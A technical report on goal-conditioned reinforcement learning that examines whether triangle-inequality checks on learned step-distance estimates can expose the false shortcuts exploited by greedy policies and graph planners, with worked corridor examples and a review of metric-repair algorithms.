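# Triangle-inequality constraints on goal-conditioned value functions as detectors of exploited errors

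## Learned distances to goals and the exploitation of false shortcuts

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which one agent learns to reach many goals instead of performing a single fixed task. The agent is a program that acts in an environment. At each time step it receives the current state s (for a simulated robot, its position and joint angles, or a camera image), outputs an action and receives the next state. A goal g is usually another state. The agent's policy is the rule that chooses an action based on the current state and the goal. Most methods also learn a goal-conditioned value V(s,g), which scores how well the agent can reach g from s.

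When the agent scores higher for arriving sooner, V(s,g) can be converted into a distance, the number of steps the agent should need to get from s to g. True shortest distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from s to g is never longer than the distance through an intermediate state. Learned distances contain errors, and the most harmful are false shortcuts, which are estimates much shorter than any route the agent can reliably take. Checking the triangle inequality requires only the learned estimates and no trial runs, but whether it catches false shortcuts depends on which errors remain after training and which of those the agent acts on.

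### Training from recordings

In the offline setting, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and cannot try new actions. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as learning to reach any state in the data from any other in the fewest steps. The recordings include no goals or rewards, so the training procedure assigns goals in hindsight. For a recorded step from one state to the next, it picks the current state, a later state on the same trajectory, or a random state from the data as the goal, then treats the step as if the agent had been heading there.

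Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* how a value function can encode the number of steps to a goal. The reward is 0 if the current state is the goal and −1 otherwise. Each update moves V(s,g), the value of state s for goal g, towards the reward plus γ times the value of the next state. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes distant steps count for less. For a state k steps before its goal, repeated updates settle at −(1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1)). This value comes from counting steps, not from measuring length in space.

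In the mix of goals that Opryshko and colleagues report for two common agents, 50% come from later on the same trajectory (about 100 steps ahead on average), 20% are the current state, and 30% are random states. Often no recorded trajectory runs from the state to a random goal, so the network has to estimate the value from what it learned about other state-goal pairs. Good estimates make it possible to reach a goal by joining parts of different recorded trajectories, which is called stitching, but bad estimates can be false shortcuts.

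Researchers now run many of these experiments on the OGBench benchmark. In its mazes, a rolling point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid must reach goals up to 3,000 steps away, and its "stitch" datasets contain only trajectories of at most four maze cells. HIQL (Hierarchical Implicit Q-Learning; Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) trains one value function and derives two policies from it, one that proposes a subgoal some steps ahead and one that picks the actions to get there. GCIQL (goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning) trains its values by a similar regression, weighted towards the best outcomes in the data, but has a single policy and no subgoals.

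### From values to distances

Two reward conventions are common, and each has its own formula for turning a value into a number of steps d. If the agent earns 1 on arrival and 0 before it, the best possible value is V = γ^d, and so

d = log_γ V.

If the agent instead pays 1 for every step until it arrives, as HIQL and GCIQL do, the best possible value is V = −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), and so

d = log_γ(1 + (1 − γ)V).

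With γ = 0.99 and a goal 50 steps away, the value is about 0.605 under the arrival reward and about −39.5 under the step penalty, and both formulas give a distance of 50. The conversion is simpler without discounting. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) uses a penalty of 1 per step and takes −V as the distance. In every version, a value that is too high gives a distance that is too short.

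When the goal is far away, the logarithm turns small errors in the value into large errors in the distance. Under the step penalty with γ = 0.99, a goal 500 steps away has a value of −99.34 and a goal 600 steps away has a value of −99.76. An error of 0.42, on a scale that runs to 100, is enough to make 600 steps look like 500. For a goal 50 steps away, the same error changes the distance by less than one step. Opryshko and colleagues clip the value just short of its lower limit so that the logarithm stays finite. At γ = 0.99, their margin caps every distance estimate at roughly 1,145 steps, even for goals that the agent cannot reach.

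Trained agents do make larger errors in learned distance when they are further from the goal. In *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) collected near-optimal trajectories of 250 to 2,000 steps and used the second formula to convert HIQL's values along them into distances. Near the goal, the learned distances matched the true ones well. Further out, they often failed to shrink as the agent advanced along the right path, and could even grow. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to the training targets, which get noisier as the horizon grows.

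### Distances that differ in the two directions

A distance in steps need not be the same both ways. An agent on top of a ledge can drop off it in one step, while an agent at the bottom may need thirty steps to walk round by a ramp. Both numbers are correct. The mathematical object that allows for this is a quasimetric. In the definition that Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) give in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, it is a non-negative function d with d(x,x) = 0 for every state and

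d(s,w) + d(w,g) ≥ d(s,g)

for every three states. An ordinary metric would add the condition d(s,g) = d(g,s), which the ledge breaks. So a large gap between the two directions is no sign of a mistake, and any useful test has to work with the triangle inequality alone.

The triangle slack, d(s,w) + d(w,g) − d(s,g), is the extra length of the detour through w. It is never negative in a quasimetric. A triangle violation is a triple of states with negative slack, meaning that the direct distance estimate exceeds the sum of the two estimates through the middle state. Optimal distances have no violations, because any route through w to g is also a route from s to g. An ordinary network can have violations because it outputs a separate number for each pair of states, and nothing in its structure forces those numbers to satisfy the triangle inequality.

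### Who uses the distances

The simplest way to use a learned distance is a greedy policy, which takes the action leading to the state with the best value, meaning the shortest estimated distance to the goal. HIQL and GCIQL train the policy to favour recorded actions that gained value, which pushes it less strongly toward states with short estimated distances.

The other user of the distance estimates is a planner, which chains them into a route. Eysenbach and colleagues treat stored states as the nodes of a graph and use the estimated distance from one state to another as the length of the edge between them. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the shortest path through the graph, and the policy heads for the waypoints on it one at a time. Opryshko and colleagues build their graph from 4,000 states sampled from the training data, so the network has to get almost 16 million ordered pairs roughly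 right. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that some pairs may never have come up in training. If the network places two distant states close together, they write, graph search will exploit this "wormhole" and return a path on which the agent would have to teleport. Practical planners protect against this, for example by limiting edge length.

Exploitation here means choosing a route, subgoal or action because its value is wrongly high, which raises predicted success without raising real success. It requires no intent and no flaw in the search algorithm. Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, correctly finds the shortest path under the distances it is given, even when some of those distances are wrong.

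### Why choosing the shortest estimate favours errors

Suppose a planner compares 100 routes, each truly 50 steps long. The errors in their estimated lengths are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 steps. The planner picks the route with the shortest estimate. How short will that estimate be?

According to SPC for Excel's *Control Chart Constants*, the largest and smallest of 100 normal draws are 5.015 standard deviations apart on average. By symmetry, the smallest is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The expected shortest estimate is therefore 50 − 2.5 × 5, or about 37.5 steps, although the route the agent takes is actually 50 steps long.

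Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The Optimizer's Curse* that whoever picks the option with the best estimate should expect its true value to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The same effect contributes to reward over-optimisation, where a system trained against an imperfect learned reward keeps gaining predicted reward while its real performance stalls or falls. The learned reward in that case corresponds to the distance estimate here.

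*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof in two lines, restated here in terms of distances. The planner chooses the route with the shortest estimate, so that estimate is no longer than the estimate for the truly shortest route. The chosen route's true length is, by definition, no shorter than that of the truly shortest route. If the estimate for the truly shortest route is right on average, the chosen route's estimate must therefore be, on average, no longer than its true length. The proof does not require the errors to be normal or independent.

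In the examples from Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim reproduces, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three equally good options and 1.54 with ten. Equal options are the worst case, and when the three options lie one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.22. Positively correlated errors also reduce it, and many errors in a maze are probably correlated, since routes share corridors and one network produces all the estimates. But a graph of 4,000 states has far more than 100 possible routes, which pushes the disappointment up. The figure of 37.5 is best taken as an illustration of the mechanism, not a forecast for any trained agent.

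A greedy policy compares only a handful of actions, but their values barely differ, because the next step can undo a wrong one. In the HIQL paper, Park and colleagues analyze this weakness for an agent on a line that can move one unit left or right, with value errors proportional to the distance to the goal. If the errors' standard deviation is a tenth of that distance, the chance of stepping the wrong way is, by their formula, about 8% when the goal is 10 steps away, 39% at 50 steps and 44% at 100 steps, where a random choice would be wrong 50% of the time.

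Selection can also bias the values during training. Ordinary Q-learning updates a value towards the highest estimate among the next actions. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) proves that the largest of several sample averages overestimates the largest true average. An agent that can still act will sometimes run into such an error and correct it, but an offline agent cannot, as Park and colleagues note in the HIQL paper. Implicit Q-learning, on which HIQL and GCIQL build, reduces the problem by learning only from actions that occur in the data.

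The errors discussed so far have been small and evenly spread. A false shortcut is a large error in one place, and a model can contain one even if it is accurate on average. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate on randomly assigned historical data but wrong about the option it ranks highest. The predicted outcome for that option is more than half of the best possible outcome, but the real outcome is zero. The optimiser selects the option because of the model's error. Similarly, a distance function could be right for nearly all of 16 million pairs and still send the planner through one of the few that are wrong.

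Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with other evidence before choosing. The triangle inequality is a natural candidate for such evidence because it relates every distance estimate to many others.

### A folded corridor

In a corridor of eleven states, numbered 0 to 10, with one step between neighbours, the true distance between states i and j is |i − j|. If the corridor bends into a hairpin, states 0 and 10 lie side by side with only a wall between them, and a network that takes coordinates as input gets nearly the same numbers for both. Such a network might learn every distance correctly except for one false shortcut, an estimate of 2 steps from 0 to 10, where the true distance is 10.

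With goal 10, a greedy policy at state 1 steps back to state 0, because the estimated distance to the goal is 2 steps from state 0 and 8 from state 2. At state 0 it can walk to state 1, where the estimate is 9, or push against the wall and stay where the estimate is 2, so it pushes indefinitely. If it starts at state 2 or beyond, it walks to the goal.

The planner spreads the error to other pairs of states. A route from i to j over the false edge has a predicted length of i + 2 + (10 − j), which is shorter than the true distance j − i whenever j is more than six states ahead of i. An agent at state 3 with goal 10 is seven steps away, yet the planner sends it back to 0, for a predicted total of five. Only one of the 110 ordered pairs of different states has a wrong estimate, but the planner routes ten of them through the wall.

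## When optimal distances obey the triangle inequality

A triangle violation indicates an error only if the correct distances satisfy the triangle inequality. They always do in a deterministic environment, where each action has one possible outcome. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) gives a short proof. Let d(s,g) be the length of the shortest action sequence that takes the agent from s to g, or infinity if there is none. If d(s,w) or d(w,g) is infinite, the inequality d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g) holds trivially. Otherwise, following a shortest sequence from s to w and then a shortest sequence from w to g takes the agent from s to g in d(s,w) + d(w,g) steps, so the shortest sequence from s to g cannot be longer.

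The proof assumes that the first leg ends in exactly the state where the second begins, and that the second leg works the same way however the agent reached w. Several of the exceptions below arise when one of these assumptions fails.

### Random outcomes and discounting

When outcomes are random there may be no fixed action sequence to append, so the proof joins policies instead. The agent follows the best policy for reaching w until it arrives, then switches to the best policy for g. Let T be the number of steps until first arrival. Under the arrival reward, V*(s,g) is the highest expected value of γ^T that any policy achieves. What happens after w does not depend on what happened before it, so the expected discount for the whole trip is the product of the expected discounts for the two legs, V*(s,w)V*(w,g). The agent may also run into g on its way to w, which only makes it earlier. The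 best policy for g does at least as well as this one, and therefore

V*(s,g) ≥ V*(s,w)V*(w,g).

The switching policy has to remember whether it has visited w, but for a single fixed goal, the best memoryless policy does at least as well as any policy with memory. Taking logarithms to base γ turns the product into a sum and reverses the inequality, because γ is below 1, giving d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g).

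The same argument works for the average number of steps without discounting. Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021) prove that version by contradiction in *A space of goals*. If going through w took fewer steps on average than the direct optimum, the agent could go through w, so the direct optimum would not be optimal. Wang and colleagues state the inequality for optimal values in any environment whose next state depends only on the current state and action. They also prove a converse, that every quasimetric is the optimal distance of some environment.

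When the number of steps is random, however, log_γ V* is lower than the average number of steps, because discounting gives quick outcomes more weight. Suppose a trip takes 10 steps half the time and 200 steps the other half. The average is 105, but with γ = 0.99 the value is 0.519, which converts to 65 steps. A planner that budgets 65 steps for this trip will exceed its budget half the time, even though the value is correct.

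### The successor distance

Some agents learn distances by contrastive learning instead of value updates. A network learns to score a pair (s,g) high when g comes from the future of s on the same trajectory, and low when g is a random state. Its score approaches log(p(g|s)/p(g)), up to a constant, where p(g|s) is the probability that an agent starting from s is in g at a random future time, and p(g) is how common g is overall. The future time is drawn so that each step is γ times as likely as the step before it.

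The negative of this score looks like a distance, but Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, note that it is not a quasimetric, since the distance from a state to itself need not be zero. It can also violate the triangle inequality. In one of their examples, state 1 leads to 2, state 2 leads to 3, and the agent then stays in 3, so every trip from 1 to 3 passes through 2. By this report's calculation, if the starting states are spread evenly and γ = 0.99, the raw scores make the direct distance from 1 to 3 larger than the sum of the distances from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, by the equivalent of 41 steps.

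Myers and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the goal's own score. Their successor distance is

d_SD(s,g) = min over policies of log( p(g|g) / p(g|s) ).

The correction works because an agent must arrive at g before it can be there, and from then on it has the same chance of being at g as an agent that started there. So p(g|s) equals the expected value of γ^T times p(g|g). The factor p(g|g) cancels in the successor distance, leaving −log V*(s,g). Dividing by log(1/γ) gives log_γ V*, so the successor distance is the arrival-reward distance in other units. The optimal values of the previous subsection needed no correction, but contrastive scores did, and Myers and colleagues' theorem identifies it. The theorem assumes discrete states and allows infinite distances where the agent cannot reach the goal.

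Another of their examples shows how much slack the triangle inequality can have when the distances are correct. From state 1 the process moves to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and from either one to state 4. The average number of steps from 1 to 2 is infinite, since half the time the process never gets there. The successor distance is finite, log(1/γ) + log 2, which at γ = 0.99 comes to 70 steps, with 1 for the move and 69 for the one-in-two chance of reaching state 2. The distance from state 1 to state 4 is 2 steps, but the distances from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4 add up to 71.

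A distance can obey the triangle inequality under random outcomes and still be wrong. For example, N'Guyen, Moulin-Frier and Droulez (2013), in *Decision making under uncertainty*, divide the cost of each action by its probability of success and then compute shortest paths over the results. Shortest paths always obey the inequality, but the one-step distances ignore where failed attempts lead, and they call the method formally suboptimal. If a jump succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise drops the agent into a pit with no exit, their distance for the jump is 1.1 steps, while the successor distance at γ = 0.99 is about 11.5.

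### Rewards for staying at the goal, and dense rewards

The proofs so far assume that the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. Many robot benchmarks let it continue, with a penalty of 1 for every step away from the goal and none while the agent is there. *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses the same switching policy to prove that the minimum penalty under this reward also obeys the inequality. On the first leg, the penalty is at most 1 per step whether the goal is w or g. The full penalty for goal w also includes any later steps away from w, which can only increase the detour's side of the inequality.

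The cost from a state to itself can be positive, whereas a true distance would be zero. With γ = 0.99, an agent that cannot stand still and has to leave its goal on every other step has a discounted cost of about 50 even when it starts at the goal. That cost converts to a distance of 68 steps.

Liu and colleagues' theorem also requires the goal to specify a complete state and action. Benchmark goals usually specify less, such as the position of an object. For such partial goals, Liu and colleagues assume deterministic outcomes and replace the goal with the full state that satisfies it at the shortest optimal distance from the agent's starting point. That state can change with the starting point. Each individual value can therefore be represented as a distance to some full state, but the result does not cover a triangle whose middle point is a partial goal, because the first leg may end in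 one full state and the second begin in another.

*Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards* (Valieva and Banerjee, 2024) extends the claim to dense rewards, which give feedback at every step. Valieva and Banerjee add a shaping reward of γφ(next state, g) − φ(current state, g) to the step penalty, where the potential φ is a rough guess at the value. They require that φ is never below the optimal unshaped value, so the guess never overstates the remaining penalty.

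A counterexample derived here shows that this condition is not enough. By the paper's identity, the shaped optimal value is the unshaped one minus φ, so the shaped cost of a trip is its true cost minus its guessed cost. The counterexample is a V-shaped corridor with two arms of 5 steps each, whose tips are 2 steps apart in a straight line through the wall. The guessed cost is the straight-line distance. Without discounting, the trips from one tip to the bend and from the bend to the other tip each have a true cost of 5 and a guessed cost of 5, so their shaped costs are 0. The trip from tip to tip has a true cost of 10 and a guessed cost of 2, so its shaped cost is 8, which violates the triangle inequality. With γ = 0.99, the shaped cost from tip to tip falls to 7.6, and the inequality is still violated.

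The proof goes wrong on the first leg, which it scores with the shaping reward for w, even though an agent on its way to g receives the shaping reward for g. Liu and colleagues could make the same substitution safely because their step penalty does not depend on the goal. Anyone testing an agent trained with shaped rewards can avoid the problem by first adding φ back to the learned values, which recovers the unshaped ones. Valieva and Banerjee also argued in 2024 that dense rewards meeting their condition never slow learning. *Quasipseudometric Value Functions with Dense Rewards* (2025), the journal version, offers this as a conjecture.

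### Testing in steps or in discounted cost

Liu and colleagues' theorem concerns raw discounted costs, whereas V*(s,g) ≥ V*(s,w)V*(w,g) concerns distances in steps. Which one a test uses affects the violations it can find. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a network's values imply a direct distance of 300 steps and two legs of 120 steps each. This violates the triangle inequality in steps, because 300 is more than 240. Under the step penalty, the same three values are costs of 95.1 for the direct trip and 70.1 for each leg. A test on the raw costs misses this violation, because 95.1 is well below the legs' total of 140.1.

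We derive the general relation here. Let v = γ^d. If distance is measured in steps, the triangle inequality requires v(s,g) ≥ v(s,w)·v(w,g). If it is measured in raw cost, the inequality requires only v(s,g) ≥ v(s,w) + v(w,g) − 1, a bound that is lower by (1 − v(s,w))(1 − v(w,g)). Every violation in cost is therefore also a violation in steps, but not the other way round.

The gap is widest for long trips. At γ = 0.99, no cost can exceed 100, and a leg of 69 steps already has a cost of 50. If both legs are at least that long, a test on raw costs cannot detect a violation, even when the direct value implies that the goal is unreachable. In mazes with goals up to 3,000 steps away, the test is therefore useless for most of the long triangles.

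Testing in steps has its own weakness, because the logarithm magnifies small value errors at long range. If a value error of 0.42 makes a 500-step trip look like 600 steps, and both 250-step legs are estimated correctly, the test reports a violation of 100 steps. The value is wrong, but by less than half a percent of its range. A sensible test would work in steps and set its threshold according to how precise the values are at that distance. Clipping distances at a maximum, as Opryshko and colleagues do, causes no false alarms, because if either leg reaches the cap, the sum is already at least as large as any direct distance can be.

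### Policies that are not optimal

All the theorems about goal-directed agents concern optimal values. The values of a flawed policy may break the triangle inequality even when they are correct. Wang and colleagues construct an example with three states on a ring, where the agent can stay put or move to the next state. Its policy moves when the goal is one state ahead and stays put when the goal is two states ahead. Under this policy, the correct distance is 1 for each one-state trip but infinite for the two-state trip, which exceeds 1 + 1.

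Valieva and Banerjee object that training is unlikely to produce such an extreme policy, and prove that the inequality still holds under a milder assumption. In terms of values, the assumption is that the policy's value falls short of the optimal value by at least some amount k and at most 2k for every pair of states. The two legs of a detour then fall short by at least 2k in total, while the direct trip falls short by at most 2k.

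This condition is sufficient but peculiar, because it requires a loss of at least k on even the easiest one-step trip and allows a loss of at most 2k on the longest. An agent that does well near its goal and poorly far from it does not meet the condition. Suppose a policy takes the shortest route to any goal within 100 steps and a route 50% longer to any goal beyond that. Two legs of 80 steps total 160, but the policy takes 240 steps when sent directly to the final goal, which violates the triangle inequality.

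Myers and colleagues prove as a corollary that the successor distance of any fixed process obeys the triangle inequality, provided the process's behaviour does not depend on the goal. Passing through w is then one of the ways the process gets to g. This holds however aimlessly the process moves, so poor behaviour alone does not cause violations.

Recorded data often fail even this condition. Myers and colleagues note that when data come from several policies, or from a policy pursuing goals of its own, an observer can infer from the past what the agent will do next. For example, half the trajectories might run from s through w to a dead end, and the other half from elsewhere through w to g. Trajectories from s always reach w in one step. Half of those that pass through w reach g one step later, which at γ = 0.99 counts as a distance of 70 steps. No trajectory from s reaches g, so the direct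 distance from s to g is infinite, while the distance through w is 71. An agent free to choose its actions could get from s to g in two steps.

Such false alarms can affect almost every agent in use. Plain contrastive learning estimates distances under the recorded behaviour, so a dataset that requires stitching will produce violations like the one just described. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the training method used in the experiments of Liu and colleagues and of Valieva and Banerjee, learns the value of its current policy, which is not optimal until training has succeeded. HIQL and GCIQL give more weight to the best outcomes in the data but do not ignore the rest, so their values can also fall short of the optimum. In all these cases, a violation may mean only that the agent would do better to go to w first.

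Optimal distances can also break the inequality if they count more than steps. Archer and colleagues study agents that are also penalised for processing information, measured by how far their choice of action in each state departs from a default mix of actions. In a 7-by-7 grid with a very heavy information penalty, the optimal distance from a corner to the square beside it, counting both penalties, is 73.9, but going by way of the diagonal neighbour gives a total of only 10.92. This can happen because the default mix is recalculated for each goal and switching policies adds nothing to the total, so following two simple policies in turn can give a much smaller total than following one complicated policy. The agents discussed so far are penalised only for steps, so this exception does not affect them.

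### Goals with a tolerance, and states that look alike

The triangle inequality can fail when a goal counts as reached before the agent is exactly at it. Suppose an agent moves along a line of numbered positions, one position per step, and reaches a goal when it is within 1 of it. Starting from 0 with goal 5, it finishes at 4, so d(0,5) = 4. Likewise, d(5,10) = 4. But d(0,10) = 9, which is more than the sum of the two legs, 8. The inequality fails because the first leg ends at 4 and the second starts at 5, so neither counts the step between them.

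On an open line, a test can allow for this by ignoring violations no larger than the tolerance. That allowance is too small if the tolerance reaches through a thin wall, because the agent may count as having reached w while on the wrong side of the wall, and the sum of the two legs then omits the walk around it. The same problem arises when a goal specifies an ant robot's position but not its posture, since the ant may reach w on its back while the estimate for the second leg is for an upright ant.

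Wang and colleagues describe a cleaner way to handle goals that cover a set of states. They add the set to the state space as an extra point, which the agent can enter from any state in the set. Distances to this point obey the triangle inequality as long as every intermediate point is a single, fully specified state.

How much this matters depends on where the tolerance is applied. In the offline training that Opryshko and colleagues describe, the penalty stops only when the current state is the goal itself, so the values are trained to match exact distances. The tolerance applies only later, when researchers count the steps the agent takes. Comparing learned distances with these counts mixes two definitions of arrival, and the difference can be large. When Sommer and Schilling halved the tolerance on a two-jointed arm, from 0.1 to 0.05 radians, the success rate of a standard sampling planner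 fell from 98.7% to 80.3%. When agents are trained on partial goals, as in Liu and colleagues' robot tasks, the problem is in the learned values themselves.

The remaining exception arises when different states produce the same observation. Suppose a corridor 50 steps long contains two identical doors, one a step from the start s and the other a step from the goal g, and the network gets the same input w at both. The distance from s to w is 1. If half the recordings of w come from each door, the average value of w for goal g at γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 22 steps. The detour through w is then only 23 steps, while the direct distance is 50. Every number is the correct average for what the agent can see, but an agent that comes from s is always at the first door, with 49 steps to go. The switching proof does not cover this case because what follows w depends on how the agent got there.

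This problem can affect agents that work from images, though not those that receive the simulator's full state. In Sommer and Schilling's experiments, the agent sees only images, and a single image of a moving arm shows its joint angles but not how fast the joints are turning. N'Guyen and colleagues note that when states are hidden, distance should ideally be defined between beliefs, which are probability distributions over the states the agent might be in. They settle for an approximation because the space of beliefs is continuous and hard to work with.

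## What a violated triangle reveals and what a consistent estimate can hide

Where the triangle inequality should hold, a violation of v steps means that the direct estimate is too long or at least one leg estimate is too short.

To see how large the mistake must be, write each estimate as the true distance plus an error e, and let σ be the true slack of the triple. Subtracting gives

e(s,g) − e(s,w) − e(w,g) = v + σ.

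Since σ is never negative, the sizes of the three errors must add up to at least v steps, so at least one error must be v/3 or larger. A violation of 6 steps therefore proves that some estimate is off by at least 2 steps, but it does not show which one. This matters a great deal to the agent, because a direct estimate that is too long means it has overlooked a route it could take (missed stitching), while a leg that is too short creates a false shortcut.

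The same equation implies that an error produces a violation only if it is larger than the true slack, so the test can miss a large error in one leg of a detour that is much longer than the direct route.

### One wrong estimate in the corridor

In the folded corridor of eleven states, every estimate is correct except the one from 0 to 10, which is 2 instead of 10. There are 11 × 10 × 9 = 990 ordered triples of different states. The false estimate appears in 27 of them, nine times as the direct distance and eighteen times as a leg. The triangle inequality holds in the first nine because the direct distance is less than the sum of the two legs. It fails in six of the other eighteen.

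| Detour | Direct estimate | Sum of the legs | Violation | True slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 10 → 7 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 0 → 10 → 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 → 10 → 9 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 → 0 → 10 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 → 0 → 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 → 0 → 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

In each row, the violation and the true slack add up to 8, the size of the error. If the estimate from 0 to 10 is 30 instead, it is the direct distance in nine violated triples, one for each state in between, and each violation is 20 steps.

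The test is more sensitive to estimates that are too long than to ones that are too short. Every state between 0 and 10 lies on the shortest route, so the true slack there is zero and even an estimate of 11 causes nine violations. A false shortcut causes a violation only if its error exceeds the slack, which is at least 2, so estimates of 8 and 9 pass. More generally, if the agent can undo each move in one step and all other estimates are right, a single false shortcut causes a violation once it is more than two steps too short.

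One-way moves can remove even that protection. An estimate from a to b is a leg only in detours that reach a from another state or continue from b to another state. Suppose a is a platform that the robot can't climb back onto and b is a pit that it can't leave. The other leg of every such detour is then infinite, so no triple can expose a false shortcut from a to b, however short it is.

Violations are also hard to find by random sampling. Among n states, one estimate is a leg in 2(n − 2) of the n(n − 1)(n − 2) triples. With the 4,000 states that Opryshko and colleagues use, it is a leg in about one triple in eight million. *Nearly Tight Bounds on Testing of Metric Properties* (Bao, Kannan and Waingarten, 2024) gives a sampling test for symmetric distances that looks up on the order of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) entries. The test never rejects a true metric, and it rejects with probability at least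 2/3 if at least a fraction ε of the table's entries would have to change to make it a metric. One false shortcut among 16 million estimates is far too small a fraction for that guarantee to be useful.

Testing the edges that the planner has chosen makes more sense. A planned route contains few edges, and checking one as a leg against all other states takes 7,996 triples, which is trivial for a computer.

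### Locating the error by counting

A single error is easy to locate by counting how often each estimate appears in violated triples as a leg and as the direct distance. In the false shortcut example, the estimate from 0 to 10 is a leg in all six violated triples. In the other example, the estimate of 30 is the direct distance in all nine. Every other estimate appears at most once in each example. *If it ain't broke, don't fix it* (Gilbert and Jain, 2017) presents a repair heuristic that counts both roles for every distance and uses the counts to decide which distance in each violated triple to lower or raise. The paper gives no guarantee that the heuristic succeeds.

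Counting works only if most of the surrounding estimates are right, and a neural network's errors tend to come in groups. A network that places state 0 next to state 10 will probably also place state 1 too close to state 10. Suppose nearly all of its estimates are what they would be if a two-step passage led from 0 to 10. Such a passage would shorten the ten trips that the planner routed through the wall. The network underestimates nine of those distances and gets only the distance from 1 to 10 right, at 9 steps.

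The test now finds five violations, on the detours from 1 to 10 through states 0, 2, 3, 8 and 9. All five involve the direct estimate of 9, and no other estimate appears in more than one. Choosing the estimate that appears in the most violations therefore selects the only one of the ten that is correct. Lowering it to 3 removes every violation.

### Metric repair

Computer scientists call the correction of inconsistent distances metric repair, and have studied it mostly for measured data. In one version, metric nearness, the goal is to find the set of distances that obeys the triangle inequality and differs least from the original in total. *An efficient algorithm for the ℓp norm based metric nearness problem* (2022) describes a common refinement that weights each distance by how much the user trusts it. Gilbert and Jain object that nearness methods can change distances that were never wrong.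 Their version, sparse metric repair, changes as few distances as possible. *Metric Violation Distance* (Fan, Raichel and Van Buskirk, 2018) studies the same problem under that name.

The choice makes a large difference in the corridor. Minimising the sum of squared changes raises the false estimate from 2 to only 5⅓ and makes up the difference by altering eight correct estimates. Minimising the sum of absolute changes raises it to 8 and changes nothing else. Minimising the number of changed estimates also alters only the false one. Replacing it with the length of the shortest route through the remaining estimates, as Gilbert and Jain describe for repairs that only raise distances, gives the correct distance, 10.

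Asymmetric distances can be a bigger obstacle than the number of constraints. A graph of 4,000 states has 64 billion triangle constraints, and *A Projection Method for Metric-Constrained Optimization* (Veldt, Gleich and colleagues, 2018) solved related problems with up to 100 billion. But when *An Inductive Bias for Distances* (2020) adapted a standard nearness algorithm to distances that differ by direction, about 380 violations remained.

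Sparse repair is easy when every error makes a distance too long. Replacing each distance with the smallest sum of distances along any route between its two points removes all the violations, and Gilbert and Jain show that it changes only distances that were wrong. This repair takes time proportional to n³. In the corridor, it lowers the estimate of 30 to 10 and leaves the other distances unchanged.

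Repair becomes hard when distances can also be too short, as false shortcuts are. Fan, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Metric Repair on Graphs*, define a broken cycle as a closed loop in which one distance is longer than all the others combined. They prove that changing a given set of distances can repair the data if and only if the set includes at least one distance from every broken cycle. If the repair may only raise distances, the set must include one of the short ones from each. Checking a suspected set takes time proportional to n³ for n points, but finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Etgar, Gilbert and Tucker-Foltz (2026), in *Structural Tractability Frontiers for Metric Repair*, explain that only the long distance in a broken cycle can be lowered to fix it, while any of the short ones can be raised,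 so only raising involves a choice. They prove that the problem stays NP-hard even on grids where only neighbouring points have a given distance.

Bandyapadhyay, Lochet and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fix a Broken Metric*, use an example to show why repairing a metric with the fewest changes is hard. Every point is at distance 1 from a hub, and all other pairs are either 2 or 3 apart. Each pair at distance 3 violates the triangle inequality, because the path through the hub has length 2. A repair can lower that pair's distance or raise either point's distance to the hub, and raising a point's distance to the hub fixes every violation involving that point. Finding the fewest changes is then the same as solving vertex cover, which is NP-hard.

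That example depends on symmetry. If the distances to and from the hub are separate numbers, the puzzle becomes a matching problem that computers solve quickly. The hardness results for symmetric distances therefore do not automatically apply to quasimetrics.

For symmetric distances, the algorithm in *Fitting Metrics and Ultrametrics with Minimum Disagreements* (Cohen-Addad, Fan and colleagues, 2022) makes at most on the order of log *n* times as many changes as necessary, where *n* is the number of points. Bandyapadhyay and colleagues reduce this factor to the order of log *k*, where *k* is the minimum number of changes. They also give an exact algorithm whose running time grows exponentially with the number of changes but only polynomially with the number of points. It is still unknown whether a fast algorithm can always stay within a constant factor of the minimum number of changes.

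Even a perfect algorithm would not identify which estimates are wrong, because the smallest repair may not be the correct one. Gilbert and Jain's simplest example is a triangle with sides 1, 2 and 7, which can be fixed by lowering the 7 to 3, raising the 1 to 5 or raising the 2 to 6. Each repair changes one side by 4. They also corrupted path distances in random graphs of 50 nodes, so they knew which entries were wrong. Their counting method and their methods based on total change altered different sets of distances, and neither set matched the corrupted one. In the corridor with nine related errors, the smallest repair changes only the estimate that was already correct.

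### Wrong distances that pass every triangle test

In the earlier corridor with a single false shortcut, replacing every estimate with the shortest sum along any route removes all six triangle violations but raises the total error from 8 steps to 40. The false estimate stays at 2, and nine estimates that were correct become too short. The new estimate is 5 for states 7 apart, 4 for states 8 apart, and 3 for states 9 apart.

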